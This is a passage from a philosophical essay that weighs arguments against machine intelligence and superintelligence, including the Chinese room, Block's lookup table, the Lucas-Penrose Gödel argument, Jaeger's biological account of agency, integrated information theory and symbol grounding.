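3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

According to the systems reply, the system as a whole may understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, much as a processor is one part of a computer. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland similarly argued that none of a person's neurons understands English, although the whole brain does.

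Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". He argued that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does either.

This is the weakest step, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. In an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, parts of a cricket player's brain solve equations to catch a ball, though most players couldn't solve them on paper. The philosopher David Cole imagines someone asking the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast, or express his opinions. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone the running program has created, rather than Searle. Searle's ignorance of Chinese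 is not evidence against such a person understanding it.

Searle replied that the only reason to believe in this second person is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. This is a fair reply, because the systems reply shows only that his argument doesn't rule out understanding in the room, not that there is any. He also objected that by the same standard his stomach might understand things, since someone could treat food as information and digestion as a program. This resembles his later claim that a wall runs a word processor, and it has the same flaw, because the stomach wouldn't have answered differently if the questions had been different.

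The Churchlands agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but thought that networks modelled on the brain might do better. Searle had already answered that suggestion with a thought experiment in which the man in the room operates a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and turns the taps as the rulebook directs. Searle found it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. But Searle can no longer rely on what he would or wouldn't understand, because the question is now about the system of pipes. The Churchlands compared his reasoning to that of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be an electromagnetic wave.

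Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain to be one. He allowed that an artificial machine with similar neurons could also think, as could a Martian with quite different chemistry. But he claimed that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, which depends on the brain's causal powers. He did not identify these powers, and left it to science to discover what else might have them.

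Searle's argument doesn't limit what a program can do, because he stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker. A woman who passed a description of her symptoms under the door would get the same advice as from a Chinese doctor whose knowledge had been written into the rulebook, even if Searle is right that the room wouldn't understand her.

### Putting the room inside a robot

Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room doesn't understand Chinese. They propose putting it in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Its symbols would then be connected to the things they stand for, and the robot could learn their meanings much as a child does.

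Searle first responded that anyone who makes the robot reply gives up the view he was attacking, that thinking is just a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from its camera, and some of those he hands back move its arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. In his view, the camera adds nothing to the robot's understanding because it only supplies more symbols.

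The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running the right program is not enough to produce beliefs, but he defended the robot reply. He argued that Searle had shown only that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world. Other connections might work, though Fodor admitted nobody knew which. *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, proposes a "Total Turing Test" that covers everything people can do with their bodies as well as with words. Harnad thinks this test is immune to Searle's argument, but that a robot could pass it and still not have a mind.

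Lerchner, whose main argument is that a program is only a description of a physical process, reaches Searle's conclusion about robots by following a signal through one. A sensor turns heat, for example, into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a whole number. The program calculates only with such numbers, and motors turn the results into movement. Even a neural network that controls the motors directly from the sensor readings works only on numbers. Lerchner uses the term "transduction fallacy" for the mistaken belief that connecting calculation to sensors and motors turns it into experience.

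Lerchner's conclusion is narrower than Searle's. He accepts that a body can connect a robot's symbols to things outside it, so that they no longer refer only to one another as words in a dictionary do, but he denies that this would give the robot experiences. Bishop and Nasuto combine the two arguments to reject what they call "tin-can robotics", the hope that enough sensors and complex behaviour will add up to real understanding. They think a robot would also need to maintain itself as living things do and have something at stake in its own survival.

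If Searle and Lerchner are right, giving a language model a body would not supply what they think it lacks. People often object to intelligent software both because it only manipulates symbols and because it has no body, but these objections are hard to combine. Anyone who uses the Chinese room to show that software can't understand has to explain why a robot running that software could. If they agree with Fodor that the right connections to the world would help, the Chinese room is no longer an argument against every program, and they have to say which connections matter and why a server couldn't have them through a network.

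Searle's point about the camera also seems to apply to people, since the eye sends the brain electrical pulses rather than light. He could reply that the brain has the right causal powers to understand these pulses, but then understanding depends on those powers and not on having eyes. "More symbols" can still be very useful in practice. A robot that receives camera images can walk around a chair that nobody has described to it, even if Searle is in its head processing the symbols without knowing what they mean.

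### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used an imaginary machine to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. He asked whether a system that could reply sensibly to anything said to it would be intelligent in this sense.

Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagined a large team of programmers giving a machine a list of every one in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might base them on what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the user answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences,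 and the process repeats. The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

1. If the ability to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence, then this machine is intelligent.
2. The machine is not intelligent, because it only repeats what its programmers thought of.
3. Therefore, the ability to reply sensibly is not enough, and it also matters how a system produces its replies.

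Block supports the second step with a chess story. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. He seems to play brilliantly until we learn his method, and then we give the grandmasters the credit. Block extends the argument to robots. If a robot's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, only finitely many series of pictures are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a response to each. The robot could then act sensibly in every situation, but Block would still deny that it was intelligent.

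Block left open the possibility that a machine could be intelligent by following a procedure. He wrote that if engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, even though they had made it. He was arguing against the idea that the right behaviour guarantees intelligence whatever produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the lookup-table machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. One difference in behaviour would certainly appear after an hour, when the table ran out of replies. Block answered objections about the time limit by saying that the programmers could make a bigger table.

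The table would already be impossibly large for a very short conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible sequences of 100 words is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares the table's 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word sequences with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even if every atom could store a whole sequence, the table would need the atoms of 10³²⁰ universes. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but leaving them out wouldn't make the table small enough. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, far more than the number of atoms, even though 100 words take only a few minutes to type.

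Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was criticising a definition. That is a good answer where definitions are concerned. If "intelligent" meant "able to converse sensibly", calling his machine unintelligent would be a contradiction, and it doesn't seem to be one.

We can learn much less from the impossible machine about machines that could exist. These have to produce good replies with far less storage than the table needs, so they can't store a separate reply for every conversation and must use methods that apply to many cases. Choi makes this point about arithmetic. The rulebook for Searle's room has to deal with questions such as "What is 7,823 plus 4,567?" A table of sums for every pair of numbers would be infinitely long, so a finite book that could answer any such question would need rules for adding, and these rules would give answers that its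 author had never worked out.

Choi proposes measuring the difference with a ratio called intelligence density,

𝓘 = log *N* / *C*,

where *N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, meaning that none helps to predict another, and *C* is the length of the system's complete description. A table of products for single digits has about 100 entries of 7 bits, or 700 bits in total, so its score is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. As the table grows to cover larger numbers, its score falls towards zero. A program for multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers are, so its score rises without limit. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if it can go on producing new correct answers without needing a longer description.

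By this standard, a circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition, because larger numbers require more gates. This seems harsh, since every real computer runs out of memory too. The measure also has to count only correct answers. Otherwise a device that repeated its input would score very well, since it has a short description and endless outputs. Choi's conclusion about feasible machines doesn't depend on these details, because it follows from the size of the table alone.

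A real system could store some answers and work out others. To find out which it is doing, testers have to ask questions whose answers it is unlikely to have seen. Good answers to many such questions are strong evidence that it uses general methods, though its methods may differ from ours. Block imagined Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours, and thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

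Like the Chinese room, Block's argument places no limit on performance, since he stipulates that the machine converses sensibly. How a system produces its answers still matters for predicting what it will do next. A pupil who has memorised last year's exam answers may do as well on that exam as one who has learned the subject, but probably not on this year's.

### The Gödel argument

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can do something that no mechanical procedure can. They relied on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of fixed axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent formal system S that can do a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement."

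If S could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, and therefore that G is false. S would then be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G. G states exactly this, so G is true. Lucas (1961) applied this argument to machines in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*.

1. Every machine is a physical version of some formal system.
2. If a machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement that it cannot produce as true.
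3. We can see that this statement is true.
4. Therefore, no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Giving the machine G as an extra axiom doesn't help, because the result is a different machine, for which Lucas can construct a new statement. The same is true if engineers give the machine a method for adding infinitely many such statements.

Most critics think the argument fails at the third step. We can see only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove that as well. To assert G itself, we would have to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If a person's mathematical reasoning is such a system, it can't either, and the supposed advantage over the machine disappears. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* traces this reply to the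 1950s, before Lucas published his argument.

Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and try to correct them. An inconsistent machine could prove any statement, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. He also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think, but having to assume something doesn't make it true. A reasoner might also never notice an inconsistency, or might refuse to draw every conclusion that follows from it. Mathematicians can overlook errors for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the mistake until 1890.

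The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out another gap. We can construct the statement for a formal system only if we know what the system is. If the human mind follows a procedure, that procedure may be too complicated for anyone to write down, and then nobody could construct the statement that human reasoning can't prove. Lucas thought that colleagues and computers could help construct it, at least in principle.

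In 1994 Penrose gave a version of the argument that assumes a formal system F captures all his own reasoning. He knows that his reasoning is sound, meaning it leads only to truths, so he can conclude that F is sound. The enlarged system F′, which is F plus the assumption that he is F, must then be sound too. He can therefore see that the Gödel statement for F′ is true, although F′ can't prove it. But if he is F and knows it, everything he can see should be provable in F′. This is a contradiction, so Penrose concluded that no formal system captures his reasoning.

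Chalmers thinks the weakest step is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound, and has argued that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, the contradiction gives Penrose no reason to reject the assumption that his mind is a formal system. Penrose replied that mathematicians' mistakes are correctable and that only their "unassailable" conclusions matter. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found it unclear what "unassailable" meant. The word needs explaining, because many competent mathematicians believed for eleven years that Kempe's flawed proof was correct.

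Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that can never be solved. Lucas believed that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the theorem alone doesn't rule it out.

Unlike Searle and Block, Lucas and Penrose were arguing about ability. If they are right, mathematicians can do something that no machine can. But the limit would be narrow, because the statement that one machine can't prove could be an axiom of another. People may also have limits of this sort, as the philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, although everyone else can assert it without difficulty. Nobody would take this as a sign that Lucas was unintelligent.

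The second step of Lucas's argument also applies only to consistent machines. A language model can contradict itself from one answer to the next even when its hardware makes no mistakes. It may then check its work and correct it, as mathematicians do. Putting the same program in a robot would make no difference, since the program would still be a mechanical procedure.

Even if Lucas's argument were sound, it would not rule out superintelligence, which doesn't have to surpass us at every task. Lucas acknowledged that he had tried to show only that minds are better than machines in one respect, not in general. A machine with that weakness might still be a far better mathematician than any human, and in 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures that people had failed to settle.

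## Whether intelligence needs a self-maintaining being with its own goals

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks machines lack goals of their own, which even bacteria have. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that only living things are agents, meaning systems that act on their own behalf. He concludes that algorithms will never surpass people in general intelligence and that artificial superintelligence is an "unrealistic myth". His argument runs roughly as follows.

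1. General intelligence includes the ability to set one's own goals.
2. Only a system that makes and maintains itself can set its own goals.
3. Algorithms don't make or maintain themselves, even when they control a robot.
4. Therefore, no algorithm can have general intelligence.

Jaeger doesn't rule out that people might one day create a general intelligence, but he expects it to come from a biological laboratory, if it comes at all.

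### Seven marks of general intelligence

Jaeger takes his definition of general intelligence from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat. It has seven marks:

- reasoning, especially drawing inferences
- solving problems
- learning
- using common sense
- setting and adjusting goals without help
- dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations
- finding new ways to represent what one has learned.

He thinks only reasoning, problem solving and learning can be put in exact formal terms, and learning only when the lesson can be stated explicitly. In his view, AI research deals only with these three and had made very little progress on the other four since the field began in 1956.

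But a program can often do something that nobody can define formally. Programs recognise cats in photographs, for example, although there is no exact definition of a cat. Testers can also look for common sense and the handling of ambiguity, because these show up in what a system does. Given the sentence "Anna told Beth that she had won", a language model can point out that "she" could be either woman.

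Setting goals is different from doing tasks well, because two systems might do equally well at every task even if only one of them had chosen the tasks. Good's and Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence don't mention who chooses the tasks, so Jaeger's first premise adds a requirement that they don't include.

### How a cell makes itself

Jaeger's main example of a system with its own goals is a single free-living cell. Its metabolism turns food into building materials, including proteins and the fatty molecules of its outer membrane. A new protein is a long chain that usually has to fold into a particular shape to work, and it folds properly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. Transport proteins in the membrane maintain that composition by letting in nutrients and salts and removing waste.

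Metabolism, folding and transport therefore depend on one another. If the transport proteins stop working, waste builds up, the balance of salts drifts, and new proteins fold badly. Some of those proteins are enzymes, which speed up the reactions of metabolism, so metabolism slows too. The cell then can't replace the broken transport proteins, and it dies.

Biologists call this pattern *organisational closure*. Each working part of the system depends on other parts to produce it and helps to produce at least one of them. The cell still constantly takes in matter and energy, so it is closed only in this sense. A candle flame takes in matter and energy too, but it lacks this closure because it doesn't make its own wick. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) mentions a puzzle that the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr calls the starting problem. If each process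 needs the others, none can begin first. Living cells avoid the problem because they come from other cells and inherit a full set of working parts.

The language model on server A depends on outsiders at every step.

| | Living cell | Language model on server A |
|---|---|---|
| What makes its parts? | Its own metabolism | Factories make the chips, and engineers train the weights |
| What keeps the parts in working order? | Fluid that the cell itself regulates | Cooling equipment and technicians |
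| What connects it to its surroundings? | A membrane that the cell made | Cables and software that engineers installed |
| What happens if it stops? | It usually dies | Someone can start it again from the file |
| Where do its goals come from? | Its need to stay alive | Its training and the user's request |

According to Jaeger, a cell's most basic goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is acting for its own benefit, although it isn't aware of this. A program always acts for somebody else, even when its makers specify its task as loosely as "continue this text".

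Jaeger accepts that a program can imitate self-production. The mathematician John von Neumann designed patterns on a grid that build copies of themselves, and some programs rewrite their own rules as they run. But Jaeger doubts that any simulation could do everything a living thing might do. He relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that an algorithm can approximate an organism but never capture it completely. Even if Rosen was right, this limits how well a computer can model an organism. It doesn't limit how capable the computer can be, just as a car can be faster than a horse without being a complete model of one.

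### Code that builds its own reader

Engineers keep a computer's software separate from its hardware so that one machine can run many programs. Jaeger argues that organisms have no such separation. DNA resembles software in that each group of three "letters" stands for an amino acid, one of the links in a protein chain. But DNA also encodes the enzymes that read it and so helps to make its own machinery, whereas a language model doesn't make the chips it runs on. The enzymes work only after folding, a physical process that the code doesn't spell out.

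This is what Jaeger means by embodiment, a much stricter requirement than having arms and cameras. A robot doesn't meet it because engineers supply its motors and sensors. To meet it, a program would have to build its own hardware for its own purposes. Jaeger thinks this would take a new kind of computer architecture and much more adaptable materials, and he doesn't expect either soon.

Organisms and algorithms do differ, but the effect of that difference on ability is less clear. Jaeger infers that algorithms will stay "confined to the symbolic realm" and rely on people to carry their effects into the world. Yet a person can walk on an artificial leg made in a workshop, so who made a part doesn't determine what its user can do with it. Separating software from hardware also has a large advantage, because a trained network is much easier to copy than a surgeon's skill.

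Jaeger has since applied the same idea to people. Discussing his paper *The Cyborg Myth* on the Brain Inspired podcast in July 2026 (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*), he argued that people could not seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts over time. Functionalists expect gradual replacement to preserve a mind if every new part keeps the old one's role. Jaeger can answer that a neuron does more than pass on signals, because it also makes and repairs itself. This is a good reason to doubt that the finished cyborg would be alive, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could still solve problems, unless the repairs affect the signals in ways the new parts can't match.

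### Large worlds and the problem of relevance

The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished small worlds from large ones in 1954. In a small world, such as noughts and crosses, someone could list every situation and option in advance. This is impossible in a large world, because most problems are ill-defined and information is scarce or misleading. Jaeger places organisms in a large world and algorithms in a small one made up of their code, their data and the computer that runs them.

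An organism in a large world has to work out what matters before it can solve anything. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, who wrote the 2024 paper with Jaeger, Riedl and others, calls this relevance realisation. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully achieve it. To search for the relevant features of a situation, a program needs a list of candidates. Drawing up that list requires a way to tell what is relevant, which would take another search with another list, and so on forever. Rules of thumb don't stop the regress, because the program would first have to determine which rule suits the situation.

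Organisms would face the same regress if they had to justify each step, but at some point they simply respond. By Jaeger and colleagues' own account, bacteria can tell food from poison because of trial and error over countless generations, without any bacterium deciding what to consider. Training can similarly lead a neural network to respond strongly to some features of its input and hardly at all to others, without anyone having listed those features. Jaeger and colleagues would object that people chose the target of the training, so the network only mimics the ability. They allow such mimicry and insist only that it must remain incomplete, but incompleteness doesn't determine how good the mimicry can get.

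A program's world is small in its input format, since a language model receives only sequences of items from a fixed vocabulary. But a user who types "My sister won't speak to me, what should I do?" has still posed an ill-defined problem. Advice that overlooks the obvious cause of the quarrel is bad advice, so a system that regularly gives good advice has to pick out what matters, whatever we call that process.

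### The engine block and the coconut

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) makes a related argument about improvisation. It starts from *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with a goal. For example, a step lets the agent climb, and a locked door prevents entry. An engine block is meant to drive a car, but it could also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can write a complete list of its uses, and no use follows logically from another.

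A planning program could work out that the block can break coconuts only if it had the premises that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues compare programs to people who can only join Lego bricks in the standard way, while a child with scissors and sticky tape can do things the manufacturer never planned. They conclude that "algorithms cannot jury-rig".

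This is a fair criticism of planning programs that work from a list of facts typed in by programmers. It applies less well to a language model, whose training text contains much about engines, sharp corners and coconuts, and which can combine these facts when asked. Roli and colleagues could reply that the idea of cracking coconuts on an engine was already implicit in the training data. But a person also has to know that coconuts break. If such knowledge counts as a predefined world, most human improvisation happens inside one too.

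They similarly held that the flash of insight in mathematics is not algorithmic, and quoted Andrew Wiles, who described his work on Fermat's last theorem as stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch. A year later, Jaeger listed intricate proofs among the well-defined tasks that algorithms do better than people. The two positions are consistent only if intricate proofs need no insight. The proofs of famous conjectures that AI systems found in 2026 count heavily against the earlier claim, because mathematicians had searched for the necessary ideas for decades.

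Roli and colleagues also hold that an AI agent's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from its own history. In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that this history is just memory, which language models have in their weights and in the text of the conversation. The commenter is right about outputs, because two models with different training will answer the same question differently. But having memory doesn't show that a model has organisational closure, which requires the system's past activity to have produced its physical parts, not only its stored information.

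### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from physics that nobody can engineer a machine with human intelligence. Engineers can build a machine for a given job, they say, only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, and in their view nobody can model such a system well enough to make those predictions.

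Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties, any one of which is enough to make a system complex. Such a system may evolve, be driven by a flow of energy, have several forces acting in it at once, or behave differently depending on context. How its elements interact may depend on which elements they are. It may be chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start can lead to very different results. It may also be non-ergodic, which means roughly that watching it for a long time doesn't reveal stable averages that will hold in future. The brain has all seven properties. Even the flow of blood through it is partly turbulent, and turbulence is notoriously hard to calculate.

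Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that this shows only that general AI is impossible in practice with today's mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. He says some other kind of theory might succeed. He also takes Landgrebe and Smith to require a perfect imitation of the mind. They deny this, and say that nobody knows how to produce even a rough imitation of a parrot solving an unfamiliar problem.

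The weaker part of their argument is the claim that engineers need a predictive model first. Engineers train language models without starting from a theory of how people understand language. They choose a network, a way of measuring its errors and a procedure for reducing them, and they can't predict in detail what text the trained network will produce. Coping with a complex world doesn't require a complete model of it either, since sailors cross turbulent seas without solving the equations of turbulence.

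Landgrebe and Smith answer that language models aren't intelligent, because they only reproduce regularities in their training text. Following the philosopher Max Scheler, they define intelligence as behaving suitably in a new kind of situation without trial and error. We have to find out whether a program can do this by testing it on unfamiliar problems, since we can't deduce it from the mathematics of turbulence.

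### Goals that came from somewhere else

Ma and Narayanan argue against biological theories of intelligence that survival is only one difficult, long-lasting goal among others. Survival requires intelligence because the physical world is complicated, changes constantly and responds to what an organism does. A digital environment could have these features too, and a program in it could have an equally demanding goal. They regard the ability to create new goals as a human trait that intelligence doesn't require, so an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions would be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

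In their example, a person asks a language model to earn a certain sum online by a certain date. The model might look for programming work, sell small pieces of software, compare what each activity earns and drop the ones that pay badly. The person chose the final goal, but the model would have to choose most of the goals along the way. Jaeger can say that these all derive from the instruction, but many human goals also derive from other goals, as when someone learns Spanish to get a job.

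People didn't choose their most basic drives either. We feel hunger because ancestors who felt it left more descendants, yet we pursue food with great ingenuity. Jaeger would point out that natural selection is not an agent with purposes, and that hunger serves the person who feels it, while a program's goals serve its makers. This difference matters much more to whether a program has interests that anyone could harm than to how well it plans. An engineer can design an excellent bridge that she would never have chosen to build, and people have done brilliant work for causes that put their lives at risk.

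Jaeger and colleagues trace motivation to mortality. They argue that a system that can't perish or suffer damage has no reason to act, so someone else must always start an algorithm. This may be true, but it concerns how the activity begins, not how well the system performs, since a chess program can beat the person who has to start it.

### Does agency require life?

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) examine language models using three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009. An agent must separate itself from its surroundings by its own activity (individuality). Things must go well or badly for it by its own standards (normativity). It must also be the main source of its interactions with those surroundings (interactional asymmetry). A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three, because it maintains its own boundary, needs the sugar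 and swims instead of drifting.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent and call it an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that takes part in conversation. But they don't tie all agency to metabolism, and they also describe a person as a mesh of habits that maintains its identity through what the person does. For example, walking to work strengthens the habit of doing so. A model with fixed weights has no habits of this kind, because a conversation leaves it unchanged. An AI system that trained on the results of its own actions would come closer to having them, even without a metabolism.

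Other definitions don't require life. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) says a system has agency to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour to achieve coherent goals across a range of general environments. This fits how most AI researchers use the word. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) uses "agentic" for AI systems that seem to act autonomously towards goals and reserves "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves. At present, arguably only living things are agential in this sense.

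Once we distinguish the two terms, much of Jaeger's argument looks less threatening to superintelligence. Nobody needs to dispute that software is not agential. To show that software can't be superintelligent, he also needs to show that only agential systems can perform well enough. He does claim that algorithms "cannot compete with us" in situations that call for common sense or involve ambiguous information. But that is a prediction about performance, and it doesn't follow from how cells make proteins.

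Bacteria are agents by every biological definition, but they are hardly intelligent. *Modelling the Threat from AI* uses this gap between agency and intelligence to reach a very different conclusion from Jaeger's. It accepts that current systems pursue only goals that people assign, but notes that evolution produced robust agency in bacteria, slime moulds and insects long before advanced thought. It concludes that strong agency of the biological kind might emerge in digital systems that are not especially intelligent, and considers this a more plausible and immediate threat than an uncontrollable superintelligence.

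### Integrated information theory

Another reason for denying that a computer could have a mind is that a computer isn't really one thing. This idea comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. The theory starts from the observation that an experience is unified. Someone looking at a red ball doesn't have separate experiences of red and roundness. Tononi infers that whatever has the experience must also be unified, meaning that its parts affect one another so much that it couldn't be divided without losing something.

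If two on-off switches always copy each other's last position, cutting the connection between them destroys the pattern, because neither switch has anything to copy. If each switch only repeats its own last position, the cut changes nothing, so the pair is two separate things. The theory measures integration with Φ (phi), which reflects how much the least damaging cut would reduce a system's power over its own past and future states. A group of parts counts as a single entity only if its Φ is higher than that of any overlapping group.

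Tononi, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and their colleagues applied this theory to a simple computer that exactly simulated a small network of on–off units. By their measure, the network was one entity, while the computer was many small ones, each with little integration. The result for the computer was the same when it simulated a different network, because the measure depends on how the physical parts affect one another, not on which program they run. So according to the theory, even a perfect simulation of a human brain would not make an ordinary computer conscious. But a machine whose physical connections resembled the brain's might be conscious, even if it were not alive.

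These arguments concern consciousness. Tononi, Koch and their colleagues grant that a computer might one day do everything people can do without experiencing anything. A system can also be highly integrated without being intelligent. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a plain grid of logic gates that does nothing intelligent could have an enormous Φ, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Bishop and Nasuto, who think that consciousness depends on metabolism, make no claim about how well an unconscious machine could perform.

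### Weights, running copy or conversation?

Even without Φ, it is hard to say which thing would be intelligent. In an interview with Matthew Sheffield, *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, Jaeger said that no ChatGPT exists between prompts, only magnetic patterns on a disk, whereas a living being keeps updating its state even when asleep. He is right that the stored file does nothing, but a pause in activity does not show that nothing persists. Clinics keep human embryos frozen for years, with almost no activity in their cells, and some of these embryos later grow into children.

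The weights are the most durable candidate for the agent. They hold what the model has learned and general tendencies, such as refusing certain requests, but not the goal of any particular user. Suppose two people negotiating over a house both ask the same model for help. It tries to raise the price in one conversation and lower it in the other. If the weights were the agent, that agent would be working against itself.

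The process running on the chips doesn't fit the goals any better, because it may serve both conversations at once. The conversation fits them best. It includes the user's instructions and a record of what the model has tried so far, and the two sides of the negotiation count as two agents with the same skills. But a conversation may last only a few minutes, and on long projects a system often keeps its plans in files for use in later conversations. The operator could even replace the model with a newer one and continue the project from the same files, much as a law firm keeps a case when the lawyer leaves.

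The choice affects whether a system is an agent by Ward's definition. Ward notes that language models may change their behaviour in response to irrelevant details in a request's wording. A model might therefore pursue a goal coherently within each conversation but show no coherent goal across thousands of them. The conversation would then fit the definition better than the weights would.

None of these candidates is an agent by Jaeger's standard. The company that runs the model comes closer, since income from customers pays for the electricity and repairs. Jaeger and colleagues count societies and economies as complex systems in Rosen's sense because they contain organisms, but in the company, people do the maintenance.

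Bostrom's requirement that a superintelligence be a single intellect is more practical. A thousand copies of a model could meet it by sharing their findings, settling their disagreements and giving a single answer, even if they ran in a dozen cities and had little or no Φ as a group.

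## Whether understanding the world requires a body

Copies of a language model could run in many cities without ever touching anything in them, and some critics think such a system couldn't understand what it wrote about those cities. On this view, people know what "rain" means because they have stood in it, whereas a language model has been trained only on text that contains the word. This could also affect ability, since a system that doesn't know what rain is will probably make mistakes eventually about related things, such as umbrellas.

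### Harnad's Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner keeps looking up words without finding out what any of them means. Harnad thought this was difficult but might be possible, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar. They succeed because they already speak a language and know the sort of thing people write about. He thought the task would be impossible for someone with no first language.

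A program that only manipulates symbols is in the second learner's position. People can interpret its symbols, as they can interpret the words in a book, but the meaning comes from those people. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could have a meaning for the system itself.

Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. To tell two horses apart, a system needs something like a copy of the shapes they cast on its retina. To recognise a horse as a horse, it needs a filter that picks out the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. Harnad thought such a filter was probably learned, perhaps by a neural network. The name "horse" then attaches to whatever passes the filter. Once a system has connected a few words to the senses this way, it can learn others from definitions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a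 zebra looks like a striped horse, will recognise the first zebra they see. So even on Harnad's account, most words don't need their own sensory connection.

As Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad aimed this criticism only at symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules for combining symbols. Searle aimed the Chinese room at neural networks as well. Language models are neural networks, but that doesn't exempt them from Harnad's criticism, because a network trained only on text has never received the sensory input he wanted networks to process. Harnad's later *Language writ large* holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints inherent in language.

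Training on pictures doesn't satisfy Harnad either. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that he thinks it only replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–picture dictionary. This objection is harder to defend, because a horse causes the image in a camera much as it causes the image on a retina, and in 1990 Harnad described the connection between a mental filter and the things it picks out as purely causal. But he also said that this connection results from a history of interacting with those things, and a model trained on stored photographs has no such history.

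The dictionary is also a poor comparison for language models' training text, which includes timetables, arguments, recipes and accounts of what went wrong. Such text contains a lot of information about how things in the world are arranged. Someone who knew only the distances between a country's cities could draw an accurate map of them, though it might be a mirror image. Ma and Narayanan mention evidence that language models form internal representations of space and time. Harnad could reply that an accurate map is no use to someone who doesn't know what a city is. This reply is stronger against the claim that a model understands the map than against the claim that it could plan a good route.

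### Brooks's robots

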